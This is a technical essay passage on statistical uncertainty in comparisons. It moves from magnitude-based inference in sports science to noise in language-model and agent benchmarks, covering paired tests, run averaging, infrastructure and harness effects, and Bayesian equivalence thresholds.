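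The same analysis predicts that 49% of significant findings would be significant again in a study of the same size, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The replication project's 56% is close to this, although its samples were larger. Mesquida and colleagues also give a formula for the largest share of significant findings that could be false positives. With 11% power, that share is about 43%, but power is so uncertain that the maximum could be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

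Neither result can be blamed on MBI. *Proposal of a Selection Protocol for Replication of Studies* (Murphy, Mesquida and colleagues, 2022) set the rules for choosing studies, which required a statistically significant outcome and excluded Bayesian analyses. The p-values in the z-curve analysis also came from conventional hypothesis tests. Some of the papers may have reported MBI too, but the findings under test had all passed the usual significance threshold. The field would therefore have a replication problem even without MBI, and journals that refuse MBI papers have dealt with only part of that problem.

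An even smaller share of MBI findings than of significant ones would probably prove real in replications, since a "likely" label can accompany a p-value of 0.20. But a journal that published "likely" results might exaggerate true effects less than one that published only significant results. With the coach's ten athletes per group, a result must exceed 0.94 standard deviations to be significant but only 0.575 to be "likely beneficial". If the true effect were 0.2, every significant result would exaggerate it by a factor of at least 4.7, and every "likely" one by a factor of at least 2.9.

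Laboratories in the replication effort are still publishing individual studies, such as *Work-to-rest ratios in repeated sprint assessments* (2026). To find out how reliable MBI's verdicts are, they would have to replicate a random sample of "likely" findings, including those with large p-values, with enough people to tell a worthwhile effect from a trivial one.

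## How much a benchmark score varies by chance

Sports scientists have to repeat a study with new athletes to find out how much its result depended on chance. A benchmark is much easier to repeat. The company from the earlier example could run model A on the same 400 questions ten times in an afternoon. The model's score would vary between runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The ten scores would show only that kind of chance variation, which is one of two.

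### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang separates the two. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Data noise arises because some questions are harder than others, so a different set of equally good questions would give a different score. The two variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

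Suppose that a model has a probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly and that p is the average of these probabilities. If every answer is either right or wrong, then:

- data variance = the average of (pᵢ − p)²
- prediction variance = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)
- total variance = p(1 − p)

The standard error is √(variance/N), where N is the number of questions. Suppose model A always gets 240 of 400 questions right, always gets 80 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 80. Its expected accuracy is 70%. The data variance is 0.16 and the prediction variance is 0.05, so the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for data noise, 1.1 for prediction noise and 2.3 for both together.

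Averaging K runs divides only the prediction variance by K. Ten runs would cut prediction noise from 1.1 points to about 0.35, but total noise would fall only from 2.3 points to just over 2.0. The company needs more questions to reduce the rest.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, doesn't necessarily make its score less noisy either. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A less random model tends to get each question either always right or always wrong, so its score varies less between runs and depends more on which questions are in the test.

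### Comparing two models on the same questions

In a paired comparison, both models answer the same questions, and the company looks at the difference on each one. The variance of that difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models succeed and fail on the same questions. It would be zero if they had answered separate sets of questions. The company took it to be zero when it treated the two scores as unrelated, and so got a standard error of 3.2 points for model B's 3-point lead.

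When answers are marked right or wrong, only the questions on which the models disagree contribute to the variance of the difference. If A alone is right on a share *a* of the questions and B alone on a share *b*, the variance is a + b − (b − a)². Model B's 12-question lead could come from 48 questions that only B got right and 36 that only A got right, in which case the standard error is 2.3 points and p is about 0.19. It could also come from 24 and 12, in which case the standard error is 1.5 points and p is about 0.04. The scores are 70% and 73% in both cases, so a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether the lead is significant.

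Wang offers a rule of thumb for such readers. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, he found that the variance of the difference between two models of similar ability is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. The standard error of the difference is then about √(p(1 − p)/N). Pairing has halved the variance compared with treating the scores as unrelated. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the gap needed for p < 0.05:

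| Questions | Value of one question | Gap needed at 50% accuracy | Gap needed at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 points | 18 points | 14 points |
| 89 | 1.1 points | 10 points | 8 points |
| 164 | 0.6 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |

These are the gaps at which an observed difference becomes significant. A true difference of the same size would reach significance only about half the time. At 80% accuracy, the true difference would have to be about 20 points on 30 questions, or about 5 points on 500, to reach significance 80% of the time.

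The rule does not hold on multiple-choice tests where models score little better than guessing, because their answers are closer to independent and the noise is larger. Wang also excluded pairs whose difference was clear. He studied only tests with correct answers, so the rule may not hold for ratings of style or helpfulness.

### From 11 points to 2–4

Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang gives the example of two models that score near 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If each model answers every question once and the analyst treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a gap must be at least 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both typically lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

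Combining the two steps helps so much because pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty, leaving mostly prediction noise, which averaging can then remove. Wang criticizes Meta's report on its Llama 3 models for using neither step on this test. The report's unpaired 95% intervals extended about 7 points to either side, so two models had to differ by roughly 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

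The benefit is greatest for closely related models. Wang compared two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point. In a paired analysis of single answers, one version led the other by 1.7 standard errors, which was not statistically significant. When he averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the lead was 3.5 standard errors.

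With enough averaging, even small differences become statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B has a 61% chance. Enough runs would show that B is better, but if the user asked each model many times and took the most common answer, both would get every question right. Benchmark users therefore need both a standard error and something like the coach's smallest important effect.

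### What the spread across runs leaves out

Many researchers measure uncertainty by running a test several times and reporting the standard deviation of the scores. Every run uses the same questions, so this standard deviation contains no data noise. A model that always gave the same answers would have a standard deviation of zero, even on a test of ten questions.

In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, scores from three runs of one model had standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper presents this as evidence that its scores are reproducible, but says explicitly that it is not a basis for judging whether two models differ. For that, it provides separate intervals that account for the choice of items.

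The omission can matter a lot on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can complete tasks on a computer's command line. Version 2.0 has only 89 tasks, according to Vals AI. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists top-ten scores from 77.3% to 84.7%, with 95% intervals of about ±2 to ±3 points. Wang says the benchmark's developers based their intervals on prediction noise alone. By his rule, two systems near the top that attempted each task once would need to differ by about 7.5 points, roughly the gap between first and tenth place. Systems that average several attempts need a smaller lead, but data noise still makes their scores more uncertain than the published intervals indicate. Snorkel AI notes that the intervals overlap heavily yet calls the rank order "real", a stronger claim than these results support.

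The spread across runs is enough to measure a score's uncertainty in two situations. The first is when the user cares only about these particular questions, as with the published driving exam or a set of important unsolved research problems. The second is when prediction noise is so much larger than data noise that leaving out data noise makes little difference. For the two versions of the coding model, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of the one from prediction noise, so ignoring it would make the total standard error only 1 or 2% too small. Data noise would matter more if the researchers averaged many runs, because averaging reduces only prediction noise, and the two would be about equal after 36 runs.

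### Thirty mathematics questions

AI researchers often test mathematical reasoning on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students that has 30 questions a year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on the 2024 questions with 20 random seeds each (a seed is a number that fixes the model's random choices). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their three mathematics tests, with scores varying most on the smaller tests. Fifteen points is too large for an ordinary standard deviation on AIME, which can't exceed about 9 points if the 30 questions are independent, so the figure probably describes the full spread between seeds. Either way, luck can easily add one or two correct answers, each worth 3.3 points.

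For one small model, the gains that several new training methods had reported over it fell entirely within the range of scores that the original model produced under different seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. Two other papers show how much averaging helps:

- *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scored models on eight answers per question. Across 16 seeds, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was about 2 to 6 points.
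- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points.

These results roughly match the formula for prediction noise. If the average prediction variance per question is 0.1, the standard deviation on 30 questions is 5.8 points with one answer per question, 2.0 with eight and 1.0 with 32. But a model with 30% accuracy and this much prediction noise would also have about 6 points of data noise, which more answers per question would not reduce.

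The self-distillation paper treats differences of a point or less as noise. That threshold is too low, even if only these 30 questions matter. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so it must be nearly 3 points to be significant.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also calls single-run accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 questionable. It reports that most models do substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on those of other years. Some of this difference may arise because models saw older exams in training, but the difference shows how much a score can depend on which 30 questions a researcher picks.

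### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, choosing commands and reacting to the results, so a small random difference early on can change every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests to check the solutions. They tested three models with two kinds of surrounding software and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

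For each combination, the best and worst scores from ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Scores varied at least as much with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model produce the same output every time. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests can still change a word in the output.

In one case at temperature zero, two runs of the same model produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first run, the model then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory and solved the problem. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across runs, although the software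 started in the same state each time.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed for 80% power. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. A company that wants to know how the agents compare on other software problems must also include the data noise.

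Their measurements also allow a rough check of Wang's rule. One agent solved 34% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Prediction noise alone would give the difference between two such agents a standard error of 2.1 points. Wang's rule gives the same figure for the total standard error, which suggests that prediction noise makes up most of it. For a better agent, which solved 64% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, prediction noise accounts for only about half of the variance that the rule predicts. Repeated runs would therefore help less in comparing two strong agents.

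### Memory and time limits

Scores can differ because of the system running the benchmark, as well as the model's random choices. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which specifies how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match those on the official leaderboard. Their system stopped a task the moment it exceeded its specified resources, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

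They ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). Raising the limit to three times the specified resources cut failures of the computing system from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not clearly change the score (p = 0.40), mostly because the agent would have failed the interrupted tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while these failures fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The extra memory now let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

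Extra memory changed what the test measured. On one statistical task, some models first install a standard set of data-analysis tools, which uses up all the memory under a strict limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. Which model scores better on such a task depends on the tester's choice of memory limit.

Extra memory has a smaller effect on software problems that need less of it. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure this.

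A difference in memory shifts the score of every run in the same direction, so averaging runs on the same machine reduces prediction noise but doesn't remove this effect. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. On an 89-task benchmark that threshold is too low, because chance alone can produce larger gaps.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

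### The software around the model

An agent is a model plus a harness, also called a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, passes it the results and controls when it stops. Leaderboards often list only the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same model scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one harness and 57.8% with another.

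Not all such gaps show that the harness matters. The second gap amounts to five tasks out of 89, and by Wang's rule two single runs would have to differ by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point difference from changing only the harness on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. That difference was four tasks out of 15, with one attempt at each, and was the largest of many found across three models and four harnesses.

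To separate the effect of a harness from chance, researchers have to compare changing the harness with rerunning the same one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) did this on 45 hard tasks. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median case, and so did rerunning the same harness. At that rate, the scores from two runs of an identical agent will differ by 10 points or more about one time in 20.

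*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a larger experiment, also found that the harness had a small average effect. It ran three models with three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. The harness can still matter for a particular model, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that the direction of the effect differs between models. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can also greatly lower a score. In one study that paper cites, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

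### Prompts, graders and broken tasks

Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues cite studies in which scores shifted substantially after changes that kept the meaning the same, such as different spacing, punctuation or capital letters. If a researcher varies the wording at random for each question, this effect becomes part of prediction noise. Using the same template for every question may instead favour one model throughout.

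Graders make mistakes too. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, the grader crashed on 13 attempts because two of the harnesses used a different version of a programming tool from the grader's. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0, some because the grading was unreliable. They had already changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that scores rose most on tasks whose failures came from outdated software, unsuitable resources or wrong specifications. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If every model fails the broken tasks, a true 10-point gap between two models would appear as 7 points, however many times the benchmark was rerun.

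Missing tasks can affect a close comparison. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 67% to 71% on all 500.

A language model used as a grader may prefer longer or more confident answers. A model that writes longer answers then appears better, and a larger test only makes the false difference more statistically significant. High agreement with human graders, which researchers often cite in defence of such graders, does not rule out this bias. In simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 by several common measures, a level that researchers call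 "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent grader has little random error to mask a small bias. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the answers and using their grades to estimate and correct the bias.

### Questions that come from the same source

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. But some benchmarks contain many versions of one problem with different names and numbers, and a model that can solve one version can usually solve the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

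Survey statisticians estimate this effect with the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so with ten versions of each template the variance was 7.7 times as large as it would be for independent questions. The 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, calculated as if the problems were independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

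Shared sources matter much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. There, ρ was about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only as much precision as 26 chosen at random from the whole set.

### Where normal approximations fail

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, assumes that scores from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. On small tests, the interval can be badly wrong. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives a standard error of zero, so the interval is the single point 100%. If it gets 27 of 30 right, the interval runs from 79% to 101%.

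In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies to measure how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Arawjo found lower rates, about 91% for 100 questions and 80% for 30, partly because his simulations included many models with accuracies near 0 or 100%, where the bell curve fits worst.

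Both recommend the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. It is nearly as easy to calculate, and in Arawjo's simulations it contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time even with 15 questions. The interval is 84% to 100% for the model with 20 correct answers out of 20, and 74% to 97% for the one with 27 out of 30.

Paired comparisons on small tests have the same problem. Analysts often use the bootstrap instead of a formula, repeatedly drawing random samples from the observed questions and recalculating the difference. Arawjo found that with 30 right-or-wrong questions, 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference contained the true value only 76% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian method for this case. Arawjo prefers a simple adjustment by Bonett and Price, which was faster and performed better in the worst cases.

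The 14-point gap for 30 questions is therefore only approximate, and in practice it means a lead of five questions. At 80% accuracy, Wang's rule implies that two models will disagree on about five of the 30, so the leader would have to be right on all five. The exact probability that either of two equally good models would do this is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which just misses significance. Arawjo recommends a less conservative version of the same test, which gives 0.03.

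## The same three-way calculation in model comparisons

Machine learning researchers devised a method for judging whether a gap between two models is big enough to matter, and its arithmetic is almost identical to MBI's. Giorgio Corani and Alessio Benavoli proposed the Bayesian correlated t-test in 2015, at first only to estimate the probability that one program was more accurate than another. *Time for a Change*, a 2016 tutorial by Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, added a range of differences too small to matter, called the region of practical equivalence, and divided the probability into three parts. The tutorial credits the psychologist John Kruschke for this range and does not cite Batterham and Hopkins.

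### A test for classifiers

The test compares classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. To compare two on one data set, researchers split the data into ten parts, train both programs on nine and test them on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Ten rounds of this procedure, called cross-validation, give 100 differences in accuracy. Any two training sets share most of their data, so the differences are correlated, and an ordinary t-test produces far too many false positives.

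Nobody can estimate this correlation from the data without bias. Corani and Benavoli therefore borrowed a rule of thumb from an existing frequentist test, which sets the correlation ρ equal to the share of the data used for testing, here 0.1. With s for the standard deviation of the differences and n for their number, the standard error is:

SE = s × √(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ))

For 100 differences this is about 3.5 times as large as it would be if they were independent.

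The Bayesian version also needs a prior, and the tutorial uses a "matching" prior, which is flat for the average difference and makes the posterior the same t distribution as in the frequentist test. The tutorial's region of practical equivalence covers accuracy differences of up to 1 percentage point in either direction. The analyst then calculates how much of the posterior lies below, inside and above this region, just as an MBI spreadsheet calculates the chances that an effect is harmful, trivial or beneficial.

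On a data set called squash-unstored, a classifier known as AODE beat a simpler one, naive Bayes, by an average of 5.6 points. The posterior gave these probabilities:

- AODE better by more than 1 point: 79%
- practically equivalent: 9%
- naive Bayes better by more than 1 point: 13%

The two-sided p-value was about 0.3. Under MBI, this result would be "unclear" despite the 79%, because the 13% chance of the opposite effect is above the 5% limit. It is also undecided under the tutorial's usual rule, which requires one of the three probabilities to exceed 95%.

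### Why the threshold matters

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers match the frequentist ones. They wanted to show that researchers can draw better conclusions from the same number by reading it as a probability. Like Batterham and Hopkins, they object to testing for a difference of exactly zero. They conclude that users "need not think in terms of Type-I errors" to make decisions, because the posterior gives the probability that researchers want.

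That conclusion is safe only with a strict threshold. Under the matching prior, requiring a 95% probability that AODE is better by more than a point is the same as running a one-sided test against a 1-point difference at the 0.05 level. If the test's assumptions hold and AODE's true lead is 1 point or less, a user following this rule will wrongly declare it better at most 5% of the time. A lower threshold makes this error more common, whatever the user calls the probability.

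The tutorial derives its 95% threshold from an example in which a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision. Deciding is then better than not deciding only if the chance of being wrong is below one in 20. The tutorial also allows thresholds of 90% or 80% where the context justifies them, and 80% is close to the 75% at which MBI's "likely" begins. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how people are told to use them. The tutorial's default is 95%, whereas the review of MBI papers found none that required even "very likely".

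The Bayesian test with the 95% rule yields fewer differences than a significance test. Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets, for 540 comparisons in total. The difference was significant in 199 of them. Under the Bayesian rule, 142 of those 199 counted as differences, six counted as practical equivalence and 51 were undecided. Practical equivalence was also found in 74 of the 341 nonsignificant comparisons, which brought the total to 222 decisions.

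More than half of the equivalence verdicts came from one pair, a decision-tree program and a slightly modified version of it. Without that pair, the Bayesian rule made 179 decisions and the significance test made 195, so the Bayesian rule's advantage in the full set came from recognising near-identical programs. The equivalence region also prevents some trivial findings. On a hepatitis data set, AODE's lead over naive Bayes was significant (p = 0.048) but only 0.2 points, and the Bayesian test classed the two as equivalent.

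### A 2.4-point lead on 500 questions

Suppose a company tests two language models on the same 500 questions. Both score near 80%, and model B gets 12 more questions right than model A, a lead of 2.4 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points. The company decides that a gap of less than 1 point would not affect its choice.

With a flat prior and a normal curve, there is a 78% chance that B is better by more than a point, a 19% chance that the models are practically equivalent and a 3% chance that A is better by more than a point. MBI would classify B as "likely better". The two-sided p-value is about 0.18, and the tutorial's 95% rule would leave the comparison undecided.

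If the two models were equally good, the company would still declare one or the other the "likely" winner about 22% of the time. The verdict requires a lead of more than 1 + 0.67 × 1.8, or 2.2 points, which is 1.23 standard errors. (The limit on the chance of the opposite effect requires only 1.9 points.) The coach's rate was almost the same, 21%, because the cutoff there was a similar number of standard errors from zero.

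The next table shows several rules applied to this test. The last column shows how often each rule would produce a winner when the two models are equally good.

| Rule | Lead needed | False winners |
|---|---|---|
| MBI, "possibly" or stronger | 1.9 points | 28% |
| MBI, "likely" or stronger | 2.2 points | 22% |
| 80% probability of a lead above 1 point | 2.5 points | 16% |
| 90% probability of a lead above 1 point | 3.3 points | 7% |
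| p below 0.05 | 3.5 points | 5% |
| 95% probability of a lead above 1 point | 3.9 points | 3% |

All the probabilities in the table come from the same posterior and the same statistical philosophy, so the analyst's choice of threshold alone raises the rate of false winners from 3% to 16%. The stricter 95% rule misses more real differences. If B's true lead were 3 points, it would detect that lead only about 30% of the time.

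The company could not show that the models were equivalent either. Even if both got 400 questions right, only 42% of the posterior would lie within a point of zero. To reach 95% with tied scores, the company would need more than 6,000 questions.

### A 75% that measures something else

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) also uses the number 75%, but with a different meaning. The paper compares training methods rather than finished models. A method's score changes each time a researcher trains a new model, because the data split, the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. The paper's measure, the probability of outperforming, is the share of such runs in which method A beats method B, with both trained and tested on the same splits.

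They run two checks on this share, using a confidence interval:

- The result is significant if the lower end of the interval is above 50%, so that noise alone is an unlikely explanation.
- The result is meaningful if the upper end is above 75%, a threshold they chose to reflect the size of published improvements.

They recommend declaring A better only if the result passes both. The 75% describes the size of A's advantage, whereas the 75% in MBI describes the analyst's confidence that an advantage exists. If scores vary independently and follow bell curves of equal width, winning 75% of runs means the averages differ by about 0.95 times the standard deviation of a single run's score. The threshold therefore corresponds to MBI's smallest important effect, and with enough runs a researcher could be almost certain that A reaches it.

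The check for meaningfulness only requires the data to be compatible with a meaningful advantage. An interval from 52% to 80% would pass, although the true share could easily be 60%. MBI is similarly lenient about trivial effects, but Bouthillier and colleagues, unlike MBI, also require the data to exclude equality.

In simulations based on five machine learning tasks, their rule gave about 5% false positives and 30% false negatives. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and 75% false negatives. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gap typical of published improvements gave fewer than 5% false positives but about 90% false negatives. Researchers need 29 runs of each method to detect an advantage at the 75% threshold with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives.

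That is affordable for small models but rarely for large ones, and Bouthillier and colleagues say their framework doesn't apply to ready-made models, such as those a company sells access to. The buyer can't retrain these models but can get a related measure by asking each one the same question repeatedly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) did this with the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In one run, model A's answer was preferred on 41 prompts, but repeated runs showed a preference rate above 75% on only 23. Model B had a similar advantage on about 20 others, and neither model won consistently on the rest.

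### Learning the prior from other tests

Researchers with results from many data sets can use them to estimate a more realistic prior than a flat one. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the true differences between two classifiers on various data sets all come from one bell-shaped distribution. The model estimates the distribution's centre and spread from all the results. This distribution is then the prior for each data set and pulls the individual estimates towards the overall average.

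They prove that, under fairly general conditions, these adjusted estimates have a smaller average squared error than the raw ones. The model still needs priors for the centre and spread of the distribution, but these priors are very wide, and with dozens of data sets the results largely determine both values. Corani and colleagues keep the 1-point region and the 95% threshold.

This can change a conclusion, as it did when the 2016 tutorial compared AODE with a decision-tree program across the 54 data sets. A simpler Bayesian test, which used only the average difference on each data set, gave a 91% probability that a practical win for AODE was the most likely outcome on a new data set. The hierarchical model, which also accounted for the noise in each average, gave 46%, with 51% for practical equivalence.

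The company with 500 questions could use the same idea if it had enough earlier tests. Suppose those tests showed that true gaps between comparable models average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Using this as the prior shrinks model B's estimated lead from 2.4 points to 1.3 and lowers the chance that B is better by more than a point from 78% to 60%, so MBI's label would drop to "possibly better". But with only one benchmark and two models, the company would have to guess the standard deviation, and if the earlier models were unlike these two, the prior could be wrong for this comparison.

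Evaluators of AI models also use hierarchical models within a single study:

- *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to steady the scores on tasks with few questions.
- *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats different prompt templates as draws from a common distribution, to estimate how much a score depends on the wording when the budget allows only a few trials.
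- Google's *LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting its Gemini model for teaching, uses hierarchical regressions because the same people rated each system several times. Treating their ratings as independent would have made the results look too certain.

### Bayesian methods for language models

*SELU* (2025), a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, follows the tutorial's recommendations when comparing language models, but it defines the region of practical equivalence as ±0.1 × d, where d is the observed difference between two models' average scores divided by their standard deviation. As written, this region has zero width when two models have the same average score, which is when equivalence is most plausible. An analyst should choose the smallest important gap before seeing the scores.

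Other recent methods differ in their priors and in what they require before reaching a conclusion. The table below compares three of them. Bowyer and colleagues recommend intervals for small tests, *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) presents a ranking method, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a program for deciding when to stop testing.

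| Method | Prior | Threshold | Region of equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | uniform for each model's accuracy | 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | none |
| Hariri and colleagues | uniform for the possible outcomes on each question | 95% confidence in the order of two models, otherwise a tie | none |
| Pilditch | wide for average accuracy, with the spread between questions estimated from the data | stop when the 97% interval is narrower than 5 points | ±2 points, used to check the effect of stopping early |

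Bowyer and colleagues chose uniform priors so that only the benchmark results would determine the error bars. Like Hopkins, they worry that a subjective prior would be arbitrary and introduce bias. But if every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible for each model, half of all pairs of models should differ by more than 29 points and only 2% by less than 1 point. Few companies choosing between two leading models would expect differences to be that large so often.

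Their method can also give the probability that one model is better by any amount. For the 500-question example this would be about 91%, which sounds much more convincing than a p-value of 0.18, though both come from the same evidence. They don't propose a cutoff for this probability, and their 95% interval for the example would include zero.

The 95% in Hariri and colleagues is less strict than it looks. It is the probability that the higher-scoring model is truly better, and a gap of 1.645 standard errors is enough to reach it. With many runs, two equally good models will differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The paper's standard error also covers only prediction noise, so the ranking applies only to the questions in the test.

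Even this threshold produces many ties. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models 80 times each on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, and ties reduced the ranking from 20 places to 11. In a simulation with 30 questions, the method needed about 200 runs of each model to separate two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%.

They also tested a non-uniform prior that used results from an older version of a model to help rank its successor. In simulations, this improved the ranking when the new models had only a few runs. With 16 earlier runs per question, however, the old results eventually made the ranking less accurate than a uniform prior did. New versions changed the order of the models in about 86% of the simulations, so the evaluator has to limit how much weight the old results get.

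Pilditch uses intervals to save money rather than to decide which model is better. His program stops testing once the estimate is precise enough, which would have saved 57 to 97% of the planned attempts in nine trial settings. To check that stopping early had not changed the scores, he used a region of ±2 points and allowed a verdict of "undecided". Three of the nine settings were undecided when analysed individually. A hierarchical analysis of all nine put the average effect between −0.2 and +0.3 points, well inside the region.

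In a separate simulation where questions varied moderately in difficulty, the program's 94% intervals for right-or-wrong scores contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch notes that the program guarantees a narrow interval, but not that the interval will contain the true value at the stated rate.

Some evaluators report probabilities without any threshold. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) places a new model among six reference models and gives the probability of each position. The most likely position stayed the same with as few as 20 questions, but with ten or fewer its probability fell below 50%. Arawjo avoids the language of probability. His software uses some Bayesian intervals but labels them confidence intervals, and it does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

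## How AI developers and researchers report differences

Most researchers who introduce a benchmark compare models without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0%, or about 71, used either method.

The review started with 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened out those that clearly didn't qualify. Twenty-nine specialists sorted the remaining 522 by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

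The 16% probably overstates how common good practice is. Bean and colleagues credit GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with reporting standard deviations over several runs, but these leave out data noise. They also found that only 17% of the papers chose any questions at random, while 39% relied at least partly on data that were easy to get. When questions are chosen because they are easy to get, a researcher can calculate a correct interval and still learn little about how the models would do on other questions.

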